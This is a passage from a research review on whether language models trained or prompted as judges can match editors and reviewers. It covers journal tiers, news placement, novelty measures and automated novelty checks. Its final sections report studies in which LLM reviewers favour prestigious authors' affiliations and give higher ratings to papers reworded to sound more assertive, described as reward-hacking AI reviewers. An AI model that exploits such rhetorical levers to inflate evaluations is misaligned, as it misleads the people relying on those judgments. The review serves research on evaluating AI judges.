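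The psychology journals resemble the toy case. Two of the four journals in the exceptional tier, *Psychological Bulletin* and *Annual Review of Psychology*, mostly publish reviews. The strong tier also has four journals, including *Psychological Methods*, *Nature Reviews Psychology* and the *Journal of Environmental Psychology*. The lowest tier, limited, includes *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* and the *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology*. A model that learned to assign pitches about statistical methods or the environment to the strong tier, and pitches about religion or pregnancy to the limited tier, would get many of them right.

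The errors in economics fit the same explanation. The best model there was right more than 90% of the time when it labeled a pitch "fair" or "limited". Those tiers include journals of health economics, economic history, agriculture and culture. But it identified only 46% of the pitches from the exceptional tier, and over half of the pitches it labeled "strong" came from another tier. The top five economics journals publish on every subject, so topic is less useful for distinguishing their papers from those one tier down. The difference in quality between the top two tiers may also be smaller.

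Gong and colleagues attribute psychology's score to its standardized conventions, such as explicit hypotheses and a fixed order of sections, which should make editors' decisions more consistent. They did not measure this, and they mention checks that excluded the review journals but don't report the scores. The test with shortened pitches doesn't settle the question either, because a 50-word statement still reveals the topic.

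Their best reply is that models that matched pitches to journals using a list in the prompt still did much worse than trained ones. That is real evidence, although the lists may not agree with the researchers' tiers. The results in management also offer some support. *Personnel Psychology* is in the strong tier there and the *Journal of Personnel Psychology* is in the limited one, so topic alone can hardly separate them. The best model still scored more than twice the rate for guessing.

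A more decisive test would be to train a model on some journals from each tier and test it on others. The model should succeed if it had learned the standards of each tier, but fail if it had learned each journal's subject instead.

### How well rejections foretold citations

Even a judge that copied editors perfectly would repeat their mistakes. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) investigated those mistakes in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*. They followed manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*, and compared the citations of accepted papers with those of rejected papers that appeared elsewhere (Bloom, *Peer review and gatekeeping*, 2014). Of 1,008 manuscripts, the journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, and other journals published 757 of the rejected ones (Physics Today, *Journal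 rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, 2014).

Editors' decisions and reviewers' scores partly predicted how often papers were later cited. According to a Chinese news summary, 生物360's *分析科学同行评审的有效性* (2015), papers that editors rejected without review later had fewer citations than papers they rejected after review. Papers with lower reviewer scores also had fewer citations. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

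This is weaker evidence against the journals than it sounds, because 757 of the 819 published papers were ones they had rejected. If the decisions had been unrelated to citations, only about one of the top 14 would have been an accepted paper, and about a third of the time there would have been none. So the result doesn't show that the journals were worse than chance at spotting the very best papers. But it gives no sign that they were better, even though publication in a famous journal should have given the accepted papers an advantage in citations.

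*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reduces that advantage by comparing rejected papers with the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. The rejected papers did worse for 93% of journals and had, on average, 40.3% as many citations. In *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, a study of one social-simulation journal, accepted papers averaged 34.4 citations, and rejected papers that appeared in other journals averaged 13.7.

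Journals are therefore much better at screening out weak papers than at finding outstanding ones, as the NeurIPS experiments also showed. EASE's *B* (2016), a summary for science editors, concludes from Siler's study that methods that raise the average quality of a journal's papers may also make it more likely to reject unconventional or outstanding work. A model trained to judge papers could have the same effect if it is most confident about typical ones.

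The first cut also depends heavily on one person's discretion. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* says that a single editor often makes it quickly, based on the title, the abstract and a brief look at the paper, using loosely defined criteria such as novelty and likely interest. Editors of the same journal agreed only modestly when they screened the same submissions.

### Learning what belongs on the front page

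Newspaper editors leave a similar record, because they give the most prominent places to the stories they consider most important. Spangher, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling "Newsworthiness" for Lead-Generation Across Corpora*, trained models to tell weekday front-page articles in the *New York Times* from the rest. They trained the models on articles up to 2001 and tested them on later ones, about 11,000 from the front page and 210,000 from other pages. Given one article of each kind, the best model ranked the front-page one higher 93% of the time. A simple model that counted words did so 85% of the time.

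Newspaper sections create the same difficulty as journal subjects. The words "suffolk", "connecticut" and "knicks" were among those that one model gave the most attention in articles that weren't on the front page. A report on a Knicks basketball game normally goes in the sports pages, so a model can correctly predict that it wasn't on the front page without judging its importance.

To test whether the models had learned more than this, the researchers applied them to documents that no newspaper had sorted. A journalist who had experience making front-page decisions marked which of 100 documents from each source deserved a reporter's time. The best model's pairwise accuracy was 88% for state bills, 79% for Los Angeles city council records and 70% for appeals court opinions. These results are better evidence of news judgment than the 93%, although they rest on one journalist's judgment.

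In *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents*, Spangher, Ferrara and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which proposals before San Francisco's Board of Supervisors the *San Francisco Chronicle* would cover. They collected 13,089 proposals from 2013 to 2023 and used a chain of models to match 1,105 of them to news articles. The matching made mistakes, so some of the labels are wrong. They fine-tuned a small version of GPT-3 on proposals from before 2021 and tested it on later ones. The model's input was the proposal, details of how the board had discussed it, and the number of earlier articles about it.

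| Predictor | Pairwise accuracy | Covered proposals found with ten picks per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Word-count model | 67.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 62.6% | 40.6% |

A typical meeting dealt with 50 to 60 proposals, so ten random picks would find roughly 18% of the covered ones. Much of the signal came from simple cues, as the word-count model shows. The board also spent an average of 7.7 minutes on each covered proposal and 2.1 minutes on each of the others, so the model could partly rely on the supervisors' sense of what mattered. GPT-4 tended to miss stories of purely local interest, such as a ban on scooters.

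A model trained only on proposals from before 2017 or 2018 still found over half of those that received news coverage. Performance dropped most when the last year of training data was left out, mostly because of proposals about COVID-19. A model that learns from past coverage is likely to be weakest on unprecedented events, which are often the biggest news.

Two experienced journalists from other cities took a version of the test in which a third of the proposals had received coverage. Their F1 score, which combines the share of their choices that were right with the share of covered proposals they found, was 63.2%. The model scored 58.9%, and flagging every proposal would have scored 50%. The journalists' kappa was 0.36, close to that of the NeurIPS committees. They also preferred the model's list of ten proposals to a random list, a weak baseline, 84% of the time.

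### Homepages as thousands of daily rankings

A newspaper's front page shows only whether each article was chosen, while a news site's homepage ranks dozens of stories by size and position. *NewsHomepages* (Welsh, Kaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 363,340 captures of more than 3,000 news homepages, taken twice a day. The researchers trained a model to find the box around each article, then paired articles that were next to each other on the same page. Comparing articles from the same page accounts for differences between busy and quiet news days, but neighboring articles tend to be similar in topic, which makes the comparison harder. A small language model used the text of both articles, without authors' names or dates, to predict which one the editors had favored.

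For the *New York Times*, the best model's F1 score was 93.1% when the favored article was defined as the one with more space, and 75.2% when the definition also included position. The higher score may be due in large part to text length. The model was given the text as it appeared on the homepage, and a larger box usually has room for a longer headline and summary, so the model could have predicted an article's size from the amount of text.

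Across 13 outlets for which Welsh and colleagues give results, accuracy on size and position ranged from 57.1% to 82.0%. The lower scores may not reflect any skill. At the technology site *Ars Technica*, the model was right 64.7% of the time, but judging by its other reported scores, always giving the more common answer would have done at least as well.

Welsh and colleagues then had the models for nine outlets rank the same sets of articles. The models for Breitbart, on the right, and *Mother Jones*, on the left, agreed more than most pairs, which could mean that editors with different politics share a sense of what is newsworthy. But the Breitbart model was one of the weakest at predicting its own outlet's choices, so its rankings are poor evidence of what Breitbart's editors think. The researchers accept that they can't confirm such rankings without asking the editors to rank the same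 lists.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues tried to remove such cues in a later study, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026). Homepage placement was one of its 42 tasks, which also covered mathematics, peer review and fiction. They searched for features that predict a label without reflecting quality, such as the time of posting or traces of formatting. They removed these features from the text, compared only items that shared them, or subtracted their effect from the model's scores. They controlled for topic and length in the same ways where needed.

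Their main aim was to measure how much of each kind of judgment people could write down. For each task, they had language models propose criteria from labeled examples, scored every text on those criteria, and trained one model on the scores alone. A second model also read the text. If A is the pairwise accuracy of the criteria model and F is that of the full model, the share of the judgment that the criteria capture is

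(A − 0.5)/(F − 0.5).

If the full model scores 80% and the criteria model 74%, for example, the share is 0.24/0.30, or 80%. The share was at least 85% in journalism and 61% for acceptance decisions in peer review.

These figures complicate the claim that editors' standards are tacit. Gong and colleagues wrote their criteria in advance, and models that used them did badly. Spangher and colleagues searched past decisions for criteria and used those decisions to set the weight of each one. This captured most of what a model could learn about news editors' choices. The editors may never have stated these rules, but a machine could extract many of them from examples.

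Controlling for topic gives a fairer test of judgment for journals, because a journal's specialty is little guide to whether a particular paper is good. But in news, the topic is often the reason a story matters. A war belongs above a restaurant opening, however well written either story is. A judge that could compare only stories on the same subject would be unable to make many of the choices a front-page editor makes.

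## Can a learned judge recognise novelty?

Editors want work that is new as well as good, and newness is harder to learn from past cases than subject or style. Suppose an author submits a groundbreaking paper in March, and someone else submits an identical copy in June. Only the first is novel, but a judge that sees nothing but the text must give both the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them. Novelty depends on what came before, so a judge needs access to the earlier literature, either from training or by looking it up.

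A judge trained on past successes can also learn to reward resemblance to them. It will then favor imitations over a paper that opens a new field, because such a paper has few predecessors to resemble. To avoid this, the judge would have to learn how novel papers relate to earlier work, for example that they combine ideas nobody had combined before. Researchers were measuring such relations long before language models could read papers.

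### Unusual combinations of journals

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, used the journals that a paper cites as a rough guide to the ideas it combines. For each pair of journals, they counted how often papers published in a given year cited both. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number that each paper gave and received, to see how often the pair would occur by chance. The result is a z-score:

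z = (observed count − average count after shuffling)/(standard deviation after shuffling).

If papers cite two journals together 40 times, and shuffling the citations gives an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the pair has a z-score of −4 and is unusual. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

A paper's reference list contains many pairs, so Uzzi and colleagues summarized each paper with two numbers. The median z-score measures how conventional the paper's typical pair is. The 10th-percentile z-score shows whether the paper also contains some unusual pairs, which they defined as those with a z-score below zero. They then counted how many papers of each type became hits, defined as the top 5% by citations after eight years.

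| Typical combination | With unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than the median paper | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional than the median paper | 5.33% | 2.05% |

This is encouraging for learned judges, because the papers most likely to become hits mostly build on familiar combinations. But the journals a paper cites are a rough measure of its ideas. A paper can make a radical argument with ordinary references, or cite a distant field only in passing.

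An unusual pair may still have appeared before. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan counted only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs that were harder to combine. They represented each journal by the other journals that papers cite alongside it, and measured the similarity of two journals on a scale from 0 to 1. Each new pair adds 1 minus its similarity to the paper's novelty. Suppose a paper cites four journals, which form six pairs, and two of the pairs are new. If their similarities are 0.1 and 0.8, the paper's novelty is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

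Shi and Evans (2023) replaced counting with a model that learns from earlier papers which concepts and journals tend to occur together. The model can estimate a probability even for a combination that has never occurred, so it can distinguish an obvious next step from a strange one. Surprise is the negative logarithm of this probability. A combination with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprise of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about 10. Shi and Evans found that surprising combinations were associated with greater impact and often came from researchers working outside their own discipline. The model cannot distinguish a brilliant combination from a senseless one, since both are improbable.

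### The disruption index

The disruption index measures whether a paper displaced the work it built on, which nobody can know until later papers appear. Let N_i be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite its references but not the paper. The index is

D = (N_i − N_j)/(N_i + N_j + N_k).

If 12 later papers cite only the new paper, 4 cite both the new paper and its references, and 24 cite only its references, then D = (12 − 4)/40 = 0.2. The highest possible score is 1, which occurs when all the later papers cite the new paper and none cite its references.

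In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk reported that the average disruptiveness of papers and patents had been falling for decades. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the decline to missing data. If a database lacks the example paper's reference list, all 16 papers that cite it count towards N_i, and its score rises from 0.2 to 1. Of the papers that scored exactly 1 over a ten-year window, 98% had no recorded references. *Dimensions* (2023) counts 13 million publications without references in a single database. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that disruptiveness still declines when they exclude papers without references.

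The disruption index would have another problem even with perfect data. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) points out that N_k grows as researchers publish more papers with longer reference lists. If N_k rises from 24 to 64 in the example, the score halves to 0.1, although the citations to the paper itself are unchanged. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, found that some variants of the index match other evidence better than the original does, but they want more research before anyone uses these scores to evaluate research. The index could at most supply a learned judge with labels for old papers, and a judge trained on the faulty labels would partly learn which papers have missing references.

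### Do people reward novelty?

An experiment with grant proposals and a study of journal submissions reached different conclusions about whether evaluators favour novelty. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals at a leading research university, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied submissions to 49 journals, including *Cell* and dozens of physics journals, and found that more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted.

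The studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Boudreau's evaluators read plans, and an unusual plan may fail. The manuscripts in Teplitskiy's study described finished work, and many authors whose unusual ideas had failed probably never submitted anything. Reviewers may well mark down novel plans but favour novel work that already has results. The authors in Teplitskiy's study also chose where to submit, while Boudreau's team assigned evaluators at random. The two teams measured novelty differently too. Boudreau's looked for new pairs of keywords, while Teplitskiy's used atypical pairs of journals, as Uzzi and colleagues did.

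Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied about a million articles from 2001 and found that highly novel papers tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor than expected. This doesn't contradict Teplitskiy's result, because Wang's team knew only where papers were published, and researchers may have submitted their novel papers to less prestigious journals from the start. Novel papers also took longer to gain recognition, and they were less likely to be among the most cited when the team counted citations from only the first few years.

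This delay can reverse the label on a training example. Suppose a novel paper has 2 citations after three years and 60 after fifteen, while a conventional paper has 10 and then 30. A developer who builds training pairs from three-year counts will teach the judge to prefer the conventional paper.

The largest recent survey also suggests that scientists are cautious about untested ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models propose hypotheses based on recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and asked the preprints' authors to rate them. In total, 6,749 scientists gave 25,139 sets of ratings. Each extra point for a hypothesis's probability of being true was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to adopt it, compared with only 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also preferred ideas that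 resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. A judge trained on willingness to adopt would therefore learn a different preference from one trained on the same scientists' novelty ratings.

### Model-written ideas that seemed new

In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers to write and review ideas about prompting language models. As *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recounts, the reviewers rated AI ideas on seven topics as more novel than human ones, with no significant difference in feasibility. This was an early sign that models could impress experts, although the AI ideas did worse once other researchers carried them out.

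A reviewer can also rate an idea as novel because she hasn't read the paper it came from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that matched a model's research proposals. The experts judged that 24% of 50 proposals either paraphrased earlier work, matching its method step by step, or borrowed significantly from it. Automated plagiarism detectors did not reliably catch such copying. Si's reviewers rated different proposals, so the result doesn't show how many of those were copies. But it shows that reviewers who rate how novel an idea seems can miss earlier work that a determined search would find.

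### Searching before judging

Several systems now do that search automatically. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a language model extracts a paper's main task and up to three claimed contributions, then writes 6 to 12 search queries. In the worked example, the queries returned 2,328 results, which the system filtered to 73 papers. The model compares each contribution with the full text of the closest candidates and decides whether any of them refutes the claim to novelty. To refute a claim, the model must quote matching passages from both papers, and a program checks that the quotes are real. If they aren't, the system withdraws the refutation.

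This procedure prevents invented references, but it favors the author when the evidence is incomplete. The system can't analyze figures or reliably compare equations, and its search engine doesn't index everything. Zhang and colleagues warn that failing to refute a claim does not show that it is novel. They ran the system on more than 500 conference submissions but had not yet measured how often its judgments matched those of reviewers.

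In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such checks reject the right ideas. They took 95 papers that appeared after the judge model's training data ended and used a model to disguise each as four new proposals. The lightest disguise changed only the voice, while the heaviest rebuilt the argument from a different theoretical starting point. Each check received a proposal and up to 20 papers to compare it against. The check should reject the proposal if the original paper is among them and accept it otherwise.

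Liu and colleagues also collected 400 model-written ideas that a good check should accept. Each idea contained at least one contribution that later papers made, and a second model found none of the idea's contributions in the closest earlier papers. The table shows how often five of the checks rejected each kind of proposal.

| Check | Disguised copies, original present | Disguised copies, original missing | Ideas that later papers realized |
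|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100% | 94% | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 100% | 24% | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

Si's filter catches every copy, but it also rejects almost everything else, so its perfect score in the first column doesn't demonstrate skill. The second column is more informative because the only change to the evidence is that the original has been removed.

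ClaimNov, which Liu and colleagues built, breaks a proposal into two or three claims and retrieves similar claims from earlier papers. A model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 0 to 1. If the ratings in descending order are e₁, e₂ and so on, the coverage of the new claim is

(e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …)/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …).

With three matches rated 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the coverage is 1.3125/1.75 = 0.75, so the claim's novelty is 0.25. A stronger model then reads the list of claims and matches and judges the whole proposal. It wrongly rejected 1.5% of the ideas that were later realized, compared with 11.8% without the list. A stricter rule, which rejected any proposal with an already established central claim, wrongly rejected 56.8%. This high rate fits Uzzi's results, since even the most influential papers consist mainly of familiar material.

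The test is easier than real use in some respects. The original was in a small set of papers, so the checks did not have to find it among millions. The same model wrote and judged the proposals. And other researchers soon pursued the 400 ideas, so accepting them doesn't show that a check can recognize an idea far ahead of its field.

### How closely the systems agree with experts

Several other studies compared automated novelty checks with human verdicts. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) gave a model the most relevant papers along with expert-labeled examples. Its system counts an idea as novel if, for instance, it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation method. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) studied how ICLR reviewers argue about novelty and turned their habits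 into instructions, such as independently checking authors' claims about earlier work. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) used a panel of models that retrieve related papers and then score proposals.

| System | Test | Agreement with experts | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahid and colleagues | 32 ideas | 81%, kappa 0.59 | Not given |
| Afzal and colleagues | 182 ICLR papers | 75.3% | 62.8% |
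| *Ground, Iterate, Trace* | 98 proposals | Correlation of 0.39 | About 0.40 |

Each of these figures is weak evidence that the systems match experts. With 32 ideas, an accuracy of 81% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Afzal and colleagues tested their system on the same 182 papers they had used to design its instructions. They also used GPT-4.1 to write the system's assessments, to condense the reviewers' comments into a verdict, and to judge whether the two agreed. In the third study, the interval for the difference between the panel and people runs from −0.30 to +0.25, so the panel could be much worse than people or somewhat better.

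Access to the literature doesn't make models agree with each other either. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each searched for work similar to 415 proposed experiments. Claude judged 387 of the experiments distinct from existing work, while GPT judged 298 distinct. Their kappa was 0.27, lower than the NeurIPS committees'. They may have found different papers, or found the same ones and disagreed about how much difference counts as new.

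### Knowing the literature and judging the difference

A test can separate these explanations by giving every model the same relevant papers. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) did this with 1,381 ideas from ICLR submissions whose reviewers roughly agreed. Each idea came with an average of 25 related papers, and models rated its novelty from 1 to 5 and explained why. On the 277 test ideas, GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the points reviewers had made about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new, and they rarely included anything made up.

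GPT-5's ratings were still poor. They missed the reviewers' score by an average of 0.93 points, which tied for the best result among seven models. Given the distribution of scores, always answering "3" would have missed by only 0.86. No model correctly identified any idea in the lowest category. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, apparently because they could find something new in almost anything. Retrieval can't correct this error, because the models already had the papers and described the differences well but failed to judge how much those differences mattered.

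ICLR's forms asked about "novelty and significance" together, so the reviewers' scores don't measure novelty alone. A model that correctly rated an idea as new could lose points because reviewers thought the idea trivial. As with Gong's journal tiers, the models might also be better at ranking ideas than at scoring them, and newer models may do better at both.

A good explanation can therefore accompany a bad verdict, which matters when developers evaluate these systems. *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026) describes a system that consults about 32,000 contributions from accepted ICLR papers, along with reviewers' comments, before it writes a novelty report. Its reports scored 9.30 out of 10 on a checklist of qualities such as completeness and depth, against 8.18 for GPT-5 DeepResearch. The checklist measures the quality of the report, not whether its verdict matches the experts'. Because the system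 draws only on accepted papers, it has no examples of work that reviewers rejected as too familiar.

Experts and models can also disagree about what makes a question original. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) reconstructed the research questions behind published papers and had models write alternatives from the same background reading. In 50 comparisons between a paper's question and GPT-5.5's best alternative, one expert found the paper's question less obvious 78% of the time, and another 56% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question 82% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52% of the time.

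The models' preference is less striking than it looks, because the study counted GPT-5.5 as the winner if a model judge scored any of GPT-5.5's five questions higher than the authors' one. A judge that ranked all six at random would favour GPT-5.5 five times in six, or 83% of the time. So the model judges may have been unable to tell the questions apart, rather than biased towards generated ones. The experts could tell them apart, and complained that many generated questions were small variations on a single background paper.

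Measuring how far a question was from earlier work would not have caught this problem, because the authors' questions were closer in wording and meaning to the background papers than GPT-5.5's were. But when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini whether each question was tied too closely to one source, it rated GPT-5.5's questions as much narrower than the authors'. Gemini could detect the fault but apparently gave it little weight when judging novelty.

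Training on examples may teach a model how much weight to give such differences. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a version of the Bradley-Terry method. The same scientist had rated both hypotheses in each pair, so a harsh rater's scores were never compared with a generous one's. On new pairs, the model picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. A leading general-purpose reward model scored 49%, and a version of o4-mini that searched the web scored 43%. Models used as judges in this way did badly partly because they gave most ideas nearly the same rating.

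For comparison, conference reviewers agreed with each other about which of two papers was better 61% of the time. That figure comes from different papers and measures overall preference, so it doesn't show that the trained model beats people at recognizing novelty. But the gain over untrained models is good evidence that examples can teach part of this judgment. The scientists rated ideas based on their own papers, so they probably knew the relevant literature well. The model learned from their ratings without searching the literature itself, so it would give an idea the same score even after someone had published it.

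## Do learned judges track merit or surface features?

The model that learned from scientists' novelty ratings must use some feature of a hypothesis's text that correlates with novelty, but we can't tell which one from the model's accuracy. Training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the developers intended it. In shortcut learning, a model relies on an unintended feature that happens to work on the data. One example is treating the word "knicks" as a sign that a story belongs on an inside page.

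### Judging papers by their appearance

In an early example, *Deep Paper Gestalt*, Jia-Bin Huang (2018) trained a network to recognize good computer vision papers from pictures of their pages. He collected 5,618 papers from two leading conferences. He had no access to rejected papers, so he substituted 1,503 papers from the conferences' workshops. He arranged eight pages of each paper in a grid and shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels, which left each page 56 pixels wide, too small for the network to read the text.

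After training on papers from 2013 to 2017, the network classified 92% of the 2018 papers correctly. Always answering "conference" would have scored 80%, because 978 of the 1,225 test papers came from the conference. With a different threshold, the network rejected half of the workshop papers and only 0.4% of the conference papers. Huang's heat maps of the regions that led it to reject a paper often highlighted a partly empty last page, or the top right corner of a first page with no illustration. The network gave Huang's own paper, which had incomplete pages, a 97.4% probability of being bad.

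When Huang left the page headers in the pictures, the network scored 100%, because the headers differed between conference and workshop papers. He removed them, but other such differences may have remained. Some workshops had shorter page limits. Although he excluded papers of fewer than seven pages, workshop authors may have had less reason to fill exactly eight. Konan and colleagues point out that his evidence also mixed appearance with clues to the authors and venue.

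The researchers ran a better test on their own anonymized papers by shrinking ten pages into one image. The underlying model could transcribe only about 30% of the text from these images, compared with 80% from full-size pages, yet its accuracy in predicting ICLR decisions fell only from 68.3% to 66.1%. Appearance therefore probably helps the judge, although the words that are still legible may be enough for its predictions.

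### Human judges and the author's name

People also respond to features other than the work itself. Huber and colleagues (2022) invited 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and his former student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42. According to *Pandora's Box*, 38.5% of the researchers agreed when the invitation named Smith, 28.5% when it named Inoua and 30.7% when it named nobody. Because someone who agrees to review a laureate's paper may already be inclined to like it, the experimenters randomly gave the reviewers whose invitation had named nobody a version with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

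*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers recommended rejection 22.6% of the time with Smith's name on the paper, 48.2% with no name and 65.4% with Inoua's. This is a very large effect, though it comes from a single manuscript. A judge trained on such reviews would predict them more accurately by learning which names are famous. If the developers hid the names from the judge, the effect would remain in the labels as noise.

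Word choice also correlates with success. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, studied funded and unfunded applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the US National Science Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Applications with a higher percentage of promotional words were more likely to win funding, and had higher estimated innovativeness and predicted citations. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* examined more than 11,000 applications and found that such language could raise the odds of funding by over 50%, after adjusting for the applicant's record. A 50% increase in the odds would raise a 20% chance of funding to 27%.

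These are correlations, and researchers with better ideas may write about them with more enthusiasm. Peng and colleagues also ran computer experiments suggesting that promotional words themselves may improve the impression an application makes.

### Changing only the author

Experimenters can separate such explanations more easily with language models than with people, because a model can review the same paper thousands of times, with one detail changed, without retaining anything from the earlier versions.

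Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, had nine models review 252 ICLR submissions, each with an invented author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. They compared the ratings each paper received under different universities. One model wrote in its review, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." For accepted papers, GPT-4o Mini rated the paper higher with the stronger university 15.3% of the time and with the weaker one 6.2% of the time, and the rest were ties. All nine models favored the stronger university, but by very different amounts. The split was 25.2% to 7.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and only 1.7% to 1.1% for Llama 3.1 70B.

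When the author's profile listed 100 papers at top venues instead of none, the models gave a higher rating in roughly 20–50% of comparisons and rarely gave a lower one. Gender had smaller effects, which differed in direction between models.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also argue that the final ratings hide a stronger bias. For each review, they computed a "soft" rating by averaging all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. With Ministral 8B, the stronger university got the higher rating in 4.3% of comparisons using ordinary ratings and 68.6% using soft ones. But soft ratings rarely tie, because even a difference of a hundredth of a point counts. When ties are left out, the figures are 74% and 72%. The soft ratings therefore show that the model slightly favors the stronger university on most papers, but not that its bias is stronger than the ordinary ratings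 suggest.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured more precisely how an author's university affects a model's judgment of a paper. The study collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, attributing them to 40 invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or two little-known public universities nearby. Papers attributed to the little-known universities received quality scores 1.0% lower when the model acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer. The reviewer's rejection rate also rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. Naming an author, rather than hiding the author's identity, lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points.

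These effects are far smaller than the effect of Smith's name on human reviewers, but the experiments aren't comparable. *PNAS* had already published all ten papers, so few of them were close to rejection, and an unknown university is a weaker cue than a Nobel Prize. The large number of responses makes the estimates precise, but only for those ten papers.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues covered more papers, collecting 8,910 evaluations of 330 economics papers from four models. All four models favored papers attributed to authors from prominent institutions such as MIT over anonymous versions of the same papers, and three favored papers attributed to well-known economists. The models in these three studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

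The obvious remedy is to withhold names, as Konan, Tong and Gong did when they trained their judges, but a model may recognize a paper without them. GPT-4o-mini identified who had written six of Howell's ten papers even after the researchers deleted the names, so they had to alter the titles and abstracts too. Recognition doesn't always improve predictions, however. Konan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 recognized many of their test papers, but the decisions it claimed to remember were no more accurate than chance after they corrected for its tendency to answer "accept".

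### Changing only the wording

A judge can't read a paper without its wording, so sensitivity to wording is harder to avoid. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, spread evenly from very low to very high human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper with instructions to preserve its methods, results and meaning. Each rewrite changed one aspect of the presentation, for example by making the claims of novelty either more assertive or more cautious. Five models then rated the originals and the rewrites on ICLR's ten-point scale. The table shows the average change in rating from the original.

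| Aspect of the presentation | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favorable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Sophistication of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 |

How a paper framed its evidence and novelty affected its ratings, but fancy prose made almost no difference. The share of ratings of 6 (weak accept) or above was 13 percentage points higher when the paper emphasized its favorable comparisons than when it played them down. The gap for novelty was 12 points.

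A stricter prompt told the models not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Average ratings fell by 1.36 points, but the gap between the two ways of framing evidence grew from 0.46 to 0.72.

Some of this sensitivity may be reasonable. The rewriting models could change how a paper interpreted its results, and the automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citations, equations and code. A paper that claims less arguably offers less, so a reviewer could fairly rate it lower. Still, a cautious paper whose claims match the evidence shouldn't score below a bolder one with the same results.

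Comparing two rewrites with each other also gives better evidence than comparing one rewrite with the original. When a rewrite framed the evidence more strongly, papers that a model had first rated between 1 and 3 gained 1.05 points on average, while those first rated between 8 and 10 lost 0.19. Ratings are partly random, so an unusually low one will tend to rise on a second reading even if nobody has changed the paper.

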